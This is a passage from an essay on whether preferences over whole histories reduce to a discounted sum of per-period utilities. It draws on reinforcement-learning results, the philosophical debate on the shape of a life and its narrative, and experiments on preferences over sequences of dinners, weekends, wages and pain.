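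One-step planning also works when the discount factor varies from state to state. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) proves that an optimal policy exists, and that the standard methods of calculating it still work, under a condition called eventual discounting. This roughly means that over some long enough stretch, the discount factors multiply to less than 1 on average. However, the time spent in each state no longer determines a policy's value. A period in a state with a low factor reduces the weight of everything after it, so the order of the states matters too.

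Planning can be harder if an agent still sums rewards but doesn't rank lotteries by the expected sum. Suppose it ranks them by the expected square root of its total. If it has received nothing so far, it prefers a certain 4 to an even chance of 0 or 9, since √4 = 2 and the gamble has an expected square root of 1.5. If it already has 100, it prefers the gamble, which has an expected square root of about 10.22, compared with 10.20 for the certain 4. The best action therefore depends on the running total, which must become part of the state. Marthe and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the only continuous criteria that one-step planning can optimize exactly are the expected total and exponential utility, or criteria equivalent to these. An agent with exponential utility ranks gambles the same way however much it has already received.

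With an arbitrary ranking of histories, one-step planning fails unless the state records the relevant past, and the number of such states can grow exponentially. Planning can be hard even for fairly orderly preferences. Prajapat and colleagues study goals with diminishing returns, where a state adds less if the agent has already visited similar ones. They show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best achievable value for all such goals, even when the agent knows exactly what each action will do.

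Finding out how the world works can remain manageable, though. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) describes an agent that explores first and learns its goal afterwards. For any goal that depends on the history, the number of trials it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But this result assumes the agent has a method for finding a nearly optimal plan, which is the difficult part.

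| Assumption | What it simplifies |
|---|---|
| Separability across times | In the example with ten states, 100 numbers replace ten billion |
| Constant period utility and discount factor | Eleven numbers replace 100, and the best action in an endless future does not depend on the date |
| Memorylessness, if the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state | The agent can ignore the past and plan one step at a time |
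| Additivity | The agent can improve separate parts of a history independently |
| Expected value of a discounted sum | The discounted time in each state determines the value of a policy |

### The formula as an approximation

Even if periods affect each other's value, a defender of the formula can argue that these effects are often small enough to ignore. For goals with diminishing returns, the size of the effects limits how much value a planner can lose by ignoring them. Suppose that no period ever loses more than 10 per cent of its value because of what happens in other periods. The true value of any plan is then between 90 and 100 per cent of the sum of the values its periods would have by themselves. If S is the largest sum that any plan can reach, no plan has a true value above S, and a plan that reaches S has a true value of at least 0.9·S. A planner who maximizes the sum therefore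 gets at least 90 per cent of the best achievable value.

Prajapat and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a learning program that credits each state with the value it adds to those already visited. They measure how strongly the states' values depend on each other by the curvature c, the largest share of its value that a state can lose because of other states. The program achieves at least a share 1 − c of the best value, where c is between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is empty when c is 1.

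As an example of how the approximation can mislead, suppose a drone surveys wildlife for three periods and can move freely between areas with 10, 8 and 7 nests. If we score each period by the number of nests in view, staying over the first area scores 30 and visiting all three scores 25, so the drone should stay. But if looking at the same nests again is worthless, staying is worth 10, which is 40 per cent of the value of visiting all three. If each repeat look kept 60 per cent of the first look's value, staying would be worth 22, or 88 per cent of the best plan's value. If it kept 90 per cent, staying would be worth 28 and would be the best plan.

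Prajapat and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated survey of gorilla nests in Cameroon's Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary. The program that added up separate scores got stuck over one densely populated spot, while the program that counted only new coverage went on to other areas. In another simulation, a four-legged robot meant to cover as much ground as possible learned to stand still when its scores were additive.

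Replacing the additive score did not always require a policy with memory. In the gorilla survey, a policy that used only the drone's current state did about as well as one that used its whole history. Memory helped when an agent had to explore two rooms on either side of a corridor. The policy without memory mostly explored one side, while the one with memory learned to visit both rooms.

Programmers often have to decide how much of the past a reward should depend on. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most work in the field assumes Markov rewards. But in the video game Minecraft, it is hard to tell from a single image whether a player has sheared a sheep. One system therefore judges success from a short run of recent images, a compromise between a single state and the whole history. In other tasks, a program receives only one score, at the end. *Learning Long-Term Reward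 Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) points out that learning an arbitrary score of this kind could require trying an exponential number of histories, so researchers commonly assume that a sum of Markov rewards approximates it.

A goal can depend on the median or highest observation in a whole run, as in an example from *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022). Designers can approximate such goals with rewards for separate steps, but this usually takes a lot of work and leads to unwanted behaviour.

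In economics, the formula makes results easier to calculate, but assuming it for convenience can also determine much of the answer, such as who bears a tax on capital income. Suppose households discount utility at 5 per cent a year. In the standard growth model, they save more when the after-tax return on capital is above 5 per cent and run down their savings when it is below, so the return goes back to 5 per cent in the long run. If the return is taxed at 20 per cent, households save less until capital is scarce enough to earn 6.25 per cent before tax. Becker and Boyd conclude that workers eventually bear the whole burden of the tax. If impatience varied with consumption, the after-tax return could adjust, and the estimated cost of the tax would be lower.

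## The opposing view that order and connection matter in themselves

In a rising life of five periods, well-being goes from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and finally 9. A falling life has the same levels in reverse. Many people think the rising life is better. Without discounting, however, both lives total 25, so the reduction claim implies that they are equally good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rising life totals about 18.8 and the falling life about 22.2, so the claim implies that the falling life is better.

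The disagreement is sharper when one life has a slightly higher total. Larry Temkin, quoted in Dorsey's *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015), compares a life that rises from 10 to 90 with one that falls from 90 to 10. If the falling life ended at 12, simple addition would make it the better life.

Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* contrasts holists with atomists, who explain a thing entirely by its parts and their intrinsic properties.

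The rising and falling lives do not refute the formula by themselves, because for finite histories it allows a discount factor above 1. With a factor of 1.1, the rising life totals about 32.8 and the falling life about 28.2. Holists therefore need cases in which no choice of weights gives the right ranking. They look for such cases in the shape of a life's curve, in the story that connects its events, and in relations such as that between making a promise and keeping it.

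### Wholes and their parts

The principle behind holism is older than the debate about lives. The philosopher G. E. Moore set it out in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole "organic" if its intrinsic value, its goodness in itself, differs from that sum. Philosophers now call such wholes organic unities.

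Moore's example is the awareness of a beautiful object. A painting that nobody sees has little or no value, and awareness of something dull may also have little, but awareness of the painting is very good. Suppose the unseen painting is worth 0, awareness by itself is worth 1, and awareness of the painting is worth 10. Moore insisted that the parts keep their own values inside the whole, so the painting is still worth 0 when someone looks at it, and the extra 9 belongs only to the combination.

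A sum over states can handle this example because the painting and the viewer exist at the same time. One state contains them both, and u can give that state a value of 10. Moore's principle matters for the reduction claim only if the parts of an organic unity can lie at different times. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) applies the principle this way to the relation between how well each of a person's days goes and how well the whole life goes. But Moore warns only against taking addition for granted, so holists still need examples to show that addition fails for lives.

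### The shape of the curve

Michael Slote compares two politicians in his essay "Goods and Lives". One spends his early career out of power, then reaches high office, does great good and dies in office at a decent old age. The other reaches the same office when young and also does much good, but soon loses power and never regains it. Slote expects us to find the first man more fortunate. He explains this by saying that we give more weight to what happens late in life, and he thinks some periods of life matter more than others.

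Slote's explanation may require giving up the constant discount factor, but it still allows a sum. If a year in middle age counts for three times as much as a year of childhood, we can add up the weighted years.

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) agrees with Slote about the politicians but doubts that the timing of their success explains our reaction. Suppose a politician who knows nothing else about his life can choose whether to have ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. He would care much more if we told him that the late success would end a slow climb and the early success would come just before a collapse.

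A preference for upward trends can also be written as a weighted sum of well-being in each period. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow, whom Dorsey quotes, holds that going from a high level of well-being to a low one is bad in itself, in addition to the badness of the low level. Suppose each unit of well-being gained from one period to the next adds half a unit to the value of a life, and each unit lost subtracts half a unit. The rising life is then worth 25 + 4 = 29, and the falling life 25 − 4 = 21. Intermediate gains and losses cancel, so the total adjustment is half the difference between the last level and the first. Giving the first period a weight of 0.5, the last a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of 1 therefore produces the same values.

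The sum fails only if losses and gains count differently. Suppose a unit gained adds 1 and a unit lost subtracts 3. Three periods at 5 are worth 15. Raising the middle one to 6 gives 16 + 1 − 3 = 14, so the improvement makes the life worse. If the first and last periods are at 1 and 9 instead, the same improvement raises the value from 23 to 24. Whether 5 or 6 is better in the middle depends on the other periods, which violates separability, so no weighted sum can represent the ranking. Someone who accepts these numbers must accept that an unusually good year can make a life worse just by coming to an end, which many people will find hard to believe.

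Dorsey uses examples that contain little besides the order of good and bad times to test whether a curve's direction matters in itself. In one weekend, a person enjoys a football game with a friend on Friday, drinks too much, feels terrible on Saturday and is only slightly better on Sunday. In the other, the hangover comes first and the game is on Sunday. Dorsey sees no reason to think that the improving weekend is better, but Glasgow accepts that it is.

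Dorsey also imagines two people who spend their whole lives connected to machines that give them bare sensory pleasure. One person's pleasure steadily increases from nothing and the other's decreases to nothing, but the total is the same. Dorsey again finds it implausible that the order matters. He takes the same view of two real sporting careers. The baseball manager Jack McKeon had his greatest success in his seventies, and the football player John Riggins had his at thirty-three. Dorsey thinks both men had very good careers of the kind they had chosen, and that McKeon's later peak is no reason to prefer his life.

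Dorsey concludes that an upward curve is a sign of a good life and has no value of its own. People whose lives improve have often succeeded in some long project, while a decline often means that a project failed. If this is right, the rising and falling lives give us no reason to reject a sum over states, but the value of a successful project still needs an explanation.

Hedonists can also reply that we forget to count some of the feelings in the improving life. Someone whose life has improved can look back with satisfaction, and someone whose life has declined may feel regret. The example stipulates that the levels already include such feelings, but people may not fully accept this. If this explains their preference, the preference is no objection to a sum over states, because these feelings belong to the later states. A more recent chapter with the same title as Velleman's essay, *Well-Being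 and Time*, argues similarly that the value of a life is the good in it minus the bad, and that its narrative matters only when it affects experience.

Velleman answers that people who prefer the rising life say they do so because a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, not because the joys of old age are more intense than those of childhood. That is some evidence, although people's stated reasons may not be what produced their preference. Dorsey tries to remove the feelings from the example by imagining that O. J. Simpson, the football star who ended up in prison, minds being there but doesn't care that he used to be better off. Dorsey still thinks Simpson's life lacks something found in the life of an invented counterpart who goes from prison to a distinguished coaching career. But the coach's life also contains a successful project. When only pleasure remains, as with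 the machines, Dorsey himself no longer prefers the upward curve, as a hedonist would predict.

Bruckner, in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, argues that a shape has value only for people who want it, and can even be bad for people who want the opposite. Dorsey objects that Simpson and the coach may have no desires about the shapes of their lives, yet the shapes still seem to matter. For the reduction claim, it makes little difference who is right. The claim is about preferences over histories, so it must fit the preferences of someone who wants a certain shape for its own sake, whether or not the shape has any value beyond that. (How people actually choose between improving and declining sequences is a question for experiments.)

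### The story that connects events

Velleman's own explanation is that a later event can change the meaning of an earlier one, and so change what the earlier event contributes to the value of a life. An election victory may end years of frustration or be a brief success before years of failure. At the time, the victory feels the same and does the winner as much good in both cases, but it has a different meaning in the winner's life.

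Suppose two people suffer the same misfortune. One learns something valuable from it, while the other learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia. They are equally well off at every moment, so their lives follow the same curve. Velleman still thinks the first life is better, because the lesson redeems the misfortune by giving it a place in the person's progress, whereas the lesson from the encyclopedia only offsets it.

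Velleman argues that learning from the misfortune in the first life is better because of the story it makes possible, not because the misfortune's usefulness adds value. In his view, the usefulness of a means adds no value beyond that of the end it leads to. If it did, we would have a reason to pursue every goal by the most roundabout route.

Velleman gives a similar example about marriage. In one life, ten years of a troubled marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the first marriage becomes happy after ten years, and the couple see the difficult period as the foundation of their happiness. The two lives are equally good on each day, but Velleman thinks the second life is better because the early struggle leads to the later happiness.

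Velleman prefers the life in which the person's efforts succeed, even when both lives satisfy equally strong wishes. He supposes that the person wanted the first marriage to work but also wanted, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, and never acted on that second wish. Each life then satisfies one of the two early wishes and frustrates the other, so the divorced person's frustrated wish for the first marriage to work can't by itself explain his preference.

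These cases rule out any formula that uses only levels of well-being, even one that takes their order into account. They do not yet rule out a sum over states, because a state can record more than how well off someone is. We could give "happily married to A" a higher value than "happily married to B". To exclude this too, suppose the difficult years could have been with either partner:

- After ten hard years with A, happiness with A is better than happiness with B.
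- After ten hard years with B, happiness with B is better than happiness with A.

The first preference requires u to give happiness with A the higher value, and the second requires the opposite. Together, the preferences violate separability, as did Alice's wish for Bob to turn left once and right once. If the states describe only the present marriage, no period utility or discount factor can fit both preferences.

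Velleman also argues that adding up well-being over time gives childhood too much permanent influence. Every good early year would raise the lowest total a life could end with, and every bad one would lower the highest. But when we read the first few chapters of a biography, he says, we don't think they have already limited how good or bad the life can be. This argument seems weaker than the one about marriage. If well-being ranges from −10 to 10 and a life lasts 80 years, fifteen years at −10 reduce the highest possible total from 800 to 500. Someone could reasonably think that a terrible childhood rules out the best possible life but still allows a very good one.

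Velleman argues that adding up a person's well-being at each moment might not tell us how good their life is, just as adding their financial well-being to their emotional well-being doesn't tell us how well off they are overall. What money is worth to someone may depend on their emotional state, and assessing the two separately misses this. Likewise, assessing a moment by what is happening then leaves out its interactions with other moments. Velleman concludes that people have an interest in being well off at each moment and another in having a good life, and that neither always overrides the other. Someone might reasonably refuse treatment that would bring a few more good weeks, because dying earlier would be a better end to their story.

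Velleman applies the same reasoning to animals. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as existing over time, and therefore cannot care about one sequence of moments more than another. He infers that no sequence can be better for it, so the good and bad moments in its life do not add up, and death cannot harm it. This implies that a year of pain is no worse for a cow than a day of pain, although every painful moment is bad for it at the time. Most people would reject this, and hedonists can explain why it is wrong. Velleman could give up his claim about cows and still hold that for people, who can care about their lives as wholes, the value of a life is not just the sum of the values of its moments.

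People who share Velleman's preferences can still disagree about why some life stories are better than others. In *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, Dunkle (2021) argues that lives that get better show growth, and that growth is valuable while redemption is not. Here too, people may value improvement in itself when it is only a sign of something valuable, in this case growth. But growth is also a relation between earlier and later times, so its value doesn't reduce to a sum over states unless all that matters is how developed a person is at each time, however they got there.

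### Promises, desert and just holdings

Velleman's examples concern how good a life is for the person living it. People also care whether others keep their promises, get what they deserve and own things they are entitled to, and all of these depend on the past.

Suppose Ann gives €100 today to either her brother or a charity. Many people would prefer that she give it to her brother if she promised him the money yesterday, but they might prefer the charity if she made no promise. Adding a value for yesterday and a value for today cannot produce both preferences unless today's state includes the fact that she owes him the money.

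One reply is that breaking a promise is wrong but doesn't make a history worse, so facts about promises don't belong in the sum. This may defend a theory of how good histories are, but it doesn't defend the claim about preferences, because someone can still prefer histories in which people keep their promises.

Desert raises a similar problem, though not every concern for justice does. Velleman contrasts two ways of judging how a society distributes benefits. If only the proportions matter, we can judge how just a distribution is from the sizes of people's shares at one time, so a state can have a higher value because its distribution is more equal. But if justice depends on whether people deserve their shares, we also need to know what they have done.

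Antti Kauppinen thinks the value of a person's life depends partly on desert. As Hersch and Weltman explain in *A new well-being atomism* (2022), he calculates an event's value by multiplying three things: how much it contributes to the person's goals, how valuable those goals are, and how far the person deserves to achieve them. In his example, Fred and Greg do the same training and have the same success, but Fred loves to practise, while Greg would rather be with his family. Kauppinen thinks Greg needed more willpower, so he deserves success more and his story is better.

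Hersch and Weltman reply that disliking an activity does not always make it harder to do. If Fred is depressed and Greg is naturally dutiful, Fred may need more willpower to do something he enjoys than Greg needs to do something he dislikes. They also deny that later success makes the earlier training more valuable. On their view, the training has value if the athlete can reasonably expect it to help, just as we price an investment by its expected return rather than its actual one. For the training, this reply fits a sum over states, since what someone can reasonably expect depends on their situation at the time. It is less convincing to anyone who thinks it matters whether people actually get what they have earned.

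Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for historical principles of justice, which judge a distribution of property by how people came to have it and not only by who has what now. Under his theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired when no one owned it and to what its rightful owners voluntarily transferred to them, and past injustices should be corrected. Two villages could therefore have the same distribution of land today, but if the present owners' parents stole the land in one of them, only the other is just. Nozick's theory is about what people are entitled to rather than how good histories are, but anyone who prefers the village without the theft has a preference that present holdings alone cannot explain.

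### Returning the value to moments

Atomists can accept that relations between times matter and still hold that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. Velleman's argument needs the premise that relations to other times cannot affect how well off someone is at a particular moment. Glasgow makes this premise true by definition, but Dorsey argues that its denial is more plausible. Winning the Heisman Trophy, an award for college football players, is better for someone who has trained for years than for someone who wanders into the ceremony and wins it by accident. If this difference is already part of how well off each winner is on the night, the sum includes it. Dorsey thinks the choice between this view and Velleman's matters little, since both views can rank all lives in the same way.

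Brown replies in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* that all relational value, not just some of it, must belong to moments, because any that belonged only to the whole life would be missing from the sum. Later events can also change the significance of earlier ones, so well-being at a moment would have to depend on the future. If the award winner became conceited and lost all their friends at a party a year later, the night of the award might turn out to have been much less good for them than it seemed. Brown finds this implausible.

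Brown also thinks Dorsey's view undermines the example that started the debate, in which a rising life and a falling life are supposed to have equal totals of well-being. If the levels of well-being already include relational value, summing them makes the two lives equally good, contrary to the intuition. If they don't, adding relational value makes the totals unequal, so the lives are no longer an example of equal sums with different values.

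Hersch and Weltman accept the second possibility. They think we can draw two curves with different slopes and the same area, but such curves would not correctly describe two real lives, because changing the order of events changes how good each moment is. On their account, well-being at a moment has three components: what the moment contributes by itself, a part that depends on the past, and a part that depends on expectations of the future. If Val wins an acting award after years of obscurity, those years can make the award more valuable from then on, but the years themselves remain as bad as they were.

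Hersch and Weltman avoid Brown's objection about the future by using expectations, but this has a drawback. In an example of Dorsey's, a physicist called Albert dies a year before completing his life's work, and his student Joan completes it for his sake. Hersch and Weltman can count Albert's good reason to expect this towards the value of his life. But if a freak accident had prevented Joan from finishing, they must say that Albert's life would have been no worse. They accept this consequence, and suggest that we may be confusing the value of the project with its value for Albert.

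Under this kind of atomism, a history's value is still a sum, but not the sum over states that the reduction claim describes. Suppose both people who suffered a misfortune have a level of 2 at the time and 8 when they learn their lesson. If we add 3 to the later moment only for the person whose lesson came from the misfortune, the totals are 13 and 10. The number for the later moment then depends on what happened before it, and Bowling and colleagues showed that a sum that allows this can fit any utility function over histories.

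Campbell (2015), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, distinguishes two meanings of "the shape of a life". He argues that shapes of one kind can be good or bad for us at particular moments, and that shapes of the other kind cannot be good or bad for us at all. If he is right, we need no values that belong to a life as a whole but to no particular time in it. But a value at one time can still depend on earlier times, so Campbell's conclusion leads to a sum over states only if we treat facts such as Val's years of obscurity as part of the present state. Hersch and Weltman call having struggled in the past a present fact, but that doesn't settle whether a state description may include it.

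### Broome on lives and moments

The philosopher John Broome considered both sides of this problem. Dorsey credits Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) with suggesting that we can assign the value of a relation between two times to those times. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome turned to whole populations. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, says Broome's book aims to explain how people's well-being at particular times combines, across each life and across people, to determine which worlds are better.

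One way to value a world history is to value the world separately at each time and then combine the results. Broome objects that this separability of times leaves out the value of living a long life. Suppose that in one world a single person lives for 80 years. In another, someone lives for 40 years and, as soon as they die, a new person is born who also lives for 40 years. If everyone always has a well-being of 5, both worlds contain one person at level 5 at every moment. The two worlds must then be equally good if only the levels at each moment count, but many people would think it better for one person to live a long life than for two people to live short ones.

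This argument doesn't depend on improving curves or good stories, and it is compatible with adding up the years within each life. For example, we could subtract a fixed 50 for each person who ever lives. The world with one long life would then be worth 400 − 50 = 350, and the world with two lives would be worth 200 + 200 − 100 = 300. If we subtracted the 50 in the year each person is born, the result would again be a sum over states, as long as the states record births as well as levels of well-being.

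## What people choose when they compare sequences

Psychologists and economists have asked people to compare sequences of dinners, weekends, salaries and painful experiences, and many prefer sequences that improve. As with the rising and falling lives, this preference alone does not refute separability, because people may give later periods more weight. To test separability, an experimenter has to change something that two sequences share and see whether people's preference between them changes.

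### Dinners and weekends

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) ran such a test in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asking 51 visitors to Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry to imagine their next five Saturday dinners. In one question, they could have a fancy French dinner on either the first or the third Saturday and would eat at home on the others, and 88 per cent chose the third. In another question, both options also included an exquisite lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, and only 49 per cent chose the third for the French dinner. Under separability, the shared lobster dinner should make no difference, but at least 39 per cent of the visitors must have switched.

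People probably choose this way because they want to spread out their treats. The third Saturday is a good time for a single treat, but if there is lobster on the fifth, a French dinner on the first spreads the treats better over the five weeks.

This result is open to the same reply as the variety-loving diner's choices, since a recent French dinner may make the lobster less enjoyable. In another experiment, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 57 museum visitors to rate sequences of five weekends, each described as boring (0), moderately pleasurable (1) or very pleasurable (2). Telling people how enjoyable each weekend would be largely avoided the problem. If preferences are separable, someone who rates 1-0-0-1-2 above 2-0-0-1-1 should also rate 1-0-2-1-2 above 2-0-2-1-1, because only the shared third weekend has changed.

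The visitors' ratings often broke this rule. Changing the fourth weekend from boring to very pleasurable raised the ranking of 2-1-1-_-0, which otherwise declines, relative to other sequences with the same change. The same change lowered the relative ranking of 0-1-1-_-2, which already ends well. Statistical tests rejected separability when the second, third, fourth or fifth weekend changed, but not when the first did.

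These ratings are better evidence than the dinners, but a defender of the sum can still reply that the visitors may have imagined looking forward to the best weekend, or growing restless after two dull ones in a row. Such feelings would change how good the other weekends are, regardless of how they were labeled.

Loewenstein and Prelec explain the ratings by a taste for improvement and a taste for even spreading. At each point in a sequence, they compare the utility received so far with what an even spread of the same total would have provided by then. Let d be the shortfall at that point, which is negative if the person has already had more than an even share. The value of the sequence is then

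total utility + β·(sum of the d's) + σ·(sum of the d's, ignoring their signs)

A positive β means the person likes improvement, since a shortfall now leaves more for later. A negative σ means the person dislikes uneven sequences. If σ is 0, the formula is a weighted sum over periods, so only the dislike of uneven sequences violates separability.

To estimate these tastes, they asked 52 other visitors to rate all 30 possible orders of the same five weekends. The worst-rated order was the steadily declining 2-1-1-0-0, which averaged 3.3 out of 10. The best was 1-0-1-0-2, which averaged 7.3, compared with 6.1 for the steadily rising 0-0-1-1-2. The estimate of β was positive for 77 per cent of the visitors, and σ was negative for 67 per cent. With the value of moderately pleasurable weekends fixed halfway between those of the other two kinds, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings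 averaged 0.52. For a discounted sum it averaged 0.38, or 0.08 if the discount factor could not exceed 1. Both formulas had three adjustable numbers in these fits, so the new one did not fit better because it had more of them.

The formula only partly explains the lobster result, because it predicts a switch only for people who care more about even spreading than about improvement. The average estimates were 0.28 for β and −0.13 for σ, so someone with average tastes would choose the third Saturday both times.

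In another experiment, 48 visitors were asked to schedule one weekend with an abrasive aunt and one with friends. When the dates were this weekend and the next, 90 per cent put the aunt first, but only 52 per cent did so when the second date was six months away. Someone with a constant discount factor would choose the same order whatever the gap, with the friends first if the factor is below 1 and the aunt first if it is above 1. At least 18 of the 48 changed their order, so no constant factor fits their answers.

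### How the question affects the answer

The best-known evidence that people prefer improving sequences concerns pay. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, found that 83 per cent of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Both salaries pay the same total, but the falling one pays more of it early. At 5 per cent interest, a worker could take the falling salary, spend as if it were the rising one, and have about $1,080 left at the end.

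People preferred rising payments more strongly when the money came as wages than when it came from another source, so a rising salary may appeal partly because people associate it with doing well at work. People can also save, so we can infer little from their choice of salary about how they want to spread their spending over time. A preference for rising pay is therefore only weak evidence about separability.

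Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, point out that nearly every study of this kind had asked people to rate sequences with different trends or choose between them, which draws attention to the trend. When they used other methods, the preference for improvement mostly disappeared.

In one study, 181 Princeton undergraduates considered a medical experiment that paid $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year. They then said what final payment would make an alternative that paid only $1,000 now equally good. Anyone who likes rising payments for their own sake should accept less than $2,000. The average answer was $2,711, and only four students answered below $2,000.

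Other studies compared choosing with pricing. Of 131 people who chose when to do three unpleasant or boring tasks, 73 per cent wanted to start with the worst, a painful electric shock followed by a blood test. People who named the payment they would require asked for about the same amount whether the sequence of tasks got better or worse. In another study, 81 per cent of people who chose a date to eat three ounces of ketchup wanted to do it the same day. Among those who named a price for each date, only 14 per cent asked for less to eat it the same day than on either later date.

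Frederick and Loewenstein also let people design their own sequences. They asked 100 people waiting for jury duty in Pittsburgh to distribute 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years, and gave 90 MIT students a similar task. About half of the sequences were roughly flat, and the rest were split almost equally between rising and falling. A sum without discounting predicts flat sequences if each extra massage in a year adds less pleasure than the last and each extra headache is harder to bear, so the flat sequences are no evidence against separability. However, how people distributed massages was almost unrelated to how they distributed headaches, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.05 in the two groups, which is some evidence against the idea that each person has a single discount factor for everything.

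People's choices can depend even on how many events a question mentions. Loewenstein and Prelec found that 82 of 95 Harvard undergraduates preferred dinner at a fancy French restaurant to dinner at a local Greek restaurant. Of these 82, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. When they had to schedule both dinners, one at each date, 57 per cent put the French dinner second. The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. In that version, the two questions described nearly the same pair of histories, since most people eat at home on most nights.

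Loewenstein and Prelec also found that a deadline can make people plan to wait longer. They asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two coupons for expensive dinners. The median delay before the second dinner was 8 weeks for people without a deadline and 26 weeks for those with a two-year deadline. A deadline only removes options, so it should never make someone with a fixed ranking of histories wait longer. The two-year limit probably made people think about a longer period and spread the dinners across it.

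If people's preferences depend on whether they are choosing or pricing, or on whether someone mentions an ordinary dinner at home, then no formula for ranking histories describes them accurately. This is a problem both for the descriptive version of the reduction claim and for the idea that people have stable preferences about whole patterns. Frederick and Loewenstein conclude that people have several conflicting motives, such as dread, impatience and a wish to divide things equally, and that how a question is asked affects which of them come to mind. When 140 students answered both the preference question and the pricing question about the French and Greek dinners, 131 gave matching answers, and about two-thirds favoured having the French dinner first. Some of the apparent preference for improving sequences may therefore disappear when people reflect a little.

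### Remembered pain

Other experimenters ask people to judge experiences they have had. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), people held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the same people did this with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. Later, they chose which trial to repeat, and 69 per cent chose the longer one.

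This fits the peak-end rule, according to which people judge a past experience by its most intense and final moments and largely ignore its duration. Both trials have the same worst moment, but the longer one ends with milder pain.

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) review further evidence in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*. In a 1993 study, Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed people long and short clips of pleasant scenes, like a puppy playing, and unpleasant ones, like an amputation. The length of a clip had little effect on how people rated it once the researchers had accounted for how they felt at the peak and at the end. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman studied patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, or a treatment for kidney stones. The colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 67 minutes, but patients who had longer procedures did not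 rate the total pain as significantly worse in either group.

In a follow-up experiment, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after finishing some of the colonoscopies. These patients rated the whole procedure significantly better. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the doctors deliberately changed how the procedure ended.

Duration does matter in some experiments, however. People judged longer unpleasant noises to be worse than shorter ones. In *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998), Ariely caused pain with heat and pressure, and found that duration affected ratings of varying pain but not of constant pain. Another study found that people gave duration more weight when rating annoying sounds if they also had to estimate how long the sounds had lasted.

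Ignoring duration can also be a sensible way to answer the question. Ariely and Loewenstein imagine a colleague who is deciding whether to visit the Grand Canyon and asks how your trip was. If you say "wonderful" because you spent two weeks there and most days were slightly better than average, you will mislead your colleague. The average quality of your days is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the length of the trip. In their experiments, people paid more attention to duration when their way of answering depended less on such conversational conventions.

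### Preference or mistake

These results could mean that people value the pattern of an experience, especially how it ends. They could also come from errors of memory, since the people who chose the longer cold-water trial chose everything in the shorter trial plus 30 more seconds of pain.

Ariely and Loewenstein show that this choice does not prove that people ignored duration. Suppose someone scores a painful experience by summing the pain levels at each moment and adding the last change in level. A sequence with pain levels 2, 5 and 8 scores 15 + 3 = 18. Adding a final moment at level 4 changes the score to 19 − 4 = 15, so the longer sequence seems less bad to this person, even though they counted every moment.

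But this rule makes sense only if the episode ends when the pain does. After the shorter sequence, the person's next moment is free of pain. If we include that moment, the sequence is 2, 5, 8 and 0, with a score of 15 − 8 = 7, and the shorter sequence is clearly better. Similarly, someone who chooses the short cold-water trial has their hand out of the water for the last half-minute. Over the full 90 seconds, the short trial is at least as comfortable at every moment and ends better.

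The choice of the longer trial is therefore poor evidence for holism. Most holists would agree that replacing pain with comfort makes a history better if nothing else changes. A real preference for the longer trial would conflict with this principle as well as with the sum, so holists have as much reason as hedonists to call the choice a mistake.

Memory can't explain every result of this kind. Carol Varey and Kahneman asked people to rate sequences of pain that they had only read about. The participants rated 2-5-8 as worse overall than 2-5-8-4, even though they had no experience to misremember. But perhaps some of them thought the question was about average pain, which is 5 for the shorter sequence and 4.75 for the longer one.

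Memory errors also cannot explain the ratings of imagined weekends, because the museum visitors could see every sequence in full. The visitors might still have mispredicted how the weekends would feel. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a study in which people who ate two jellybeans in a row expected the contrast with the first to affect how much they enjoyed the second, but it did not. The two researchers also doubt that someone eating foie gras would enjoy it more by comparing it with a dinner at home thirty days earlier.

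A better experiment would rely as little as possible on memory and prediction. People could first sample each level of pain, then see both cold-water trials drawn on the same 90-second scale, including the time with the hand out of the water. If most of them chose the short trial, the original choice was probably a mistake. If they still chose the long one after being told that it only adds pain to the short one, we would have to take seriously the idea that they care about how an episode ends.

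To test separability with the same method, an experimenter could offer people two orders of the same levels of pain and then change a part that both orders share, as in the weekend study. The experimenter should also ask some participants to imagine that they will remember nothing afterwards. Otherwise, they may choose an order for the memories it will leave, and a sum can include those memories as later experiences.

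Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if a milder ending would make the patient judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. The undiscounted sum gives an answer once we include what happens later. Suppose an extra minute of milder pain adds 2 units of pain, but the better memory spares the patient 5 units of dread before the next examination. The sum then favours the extra minute. If the patient will never think about the procedure again, the extra minute only makes things worse.

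### Memories as part of consumption

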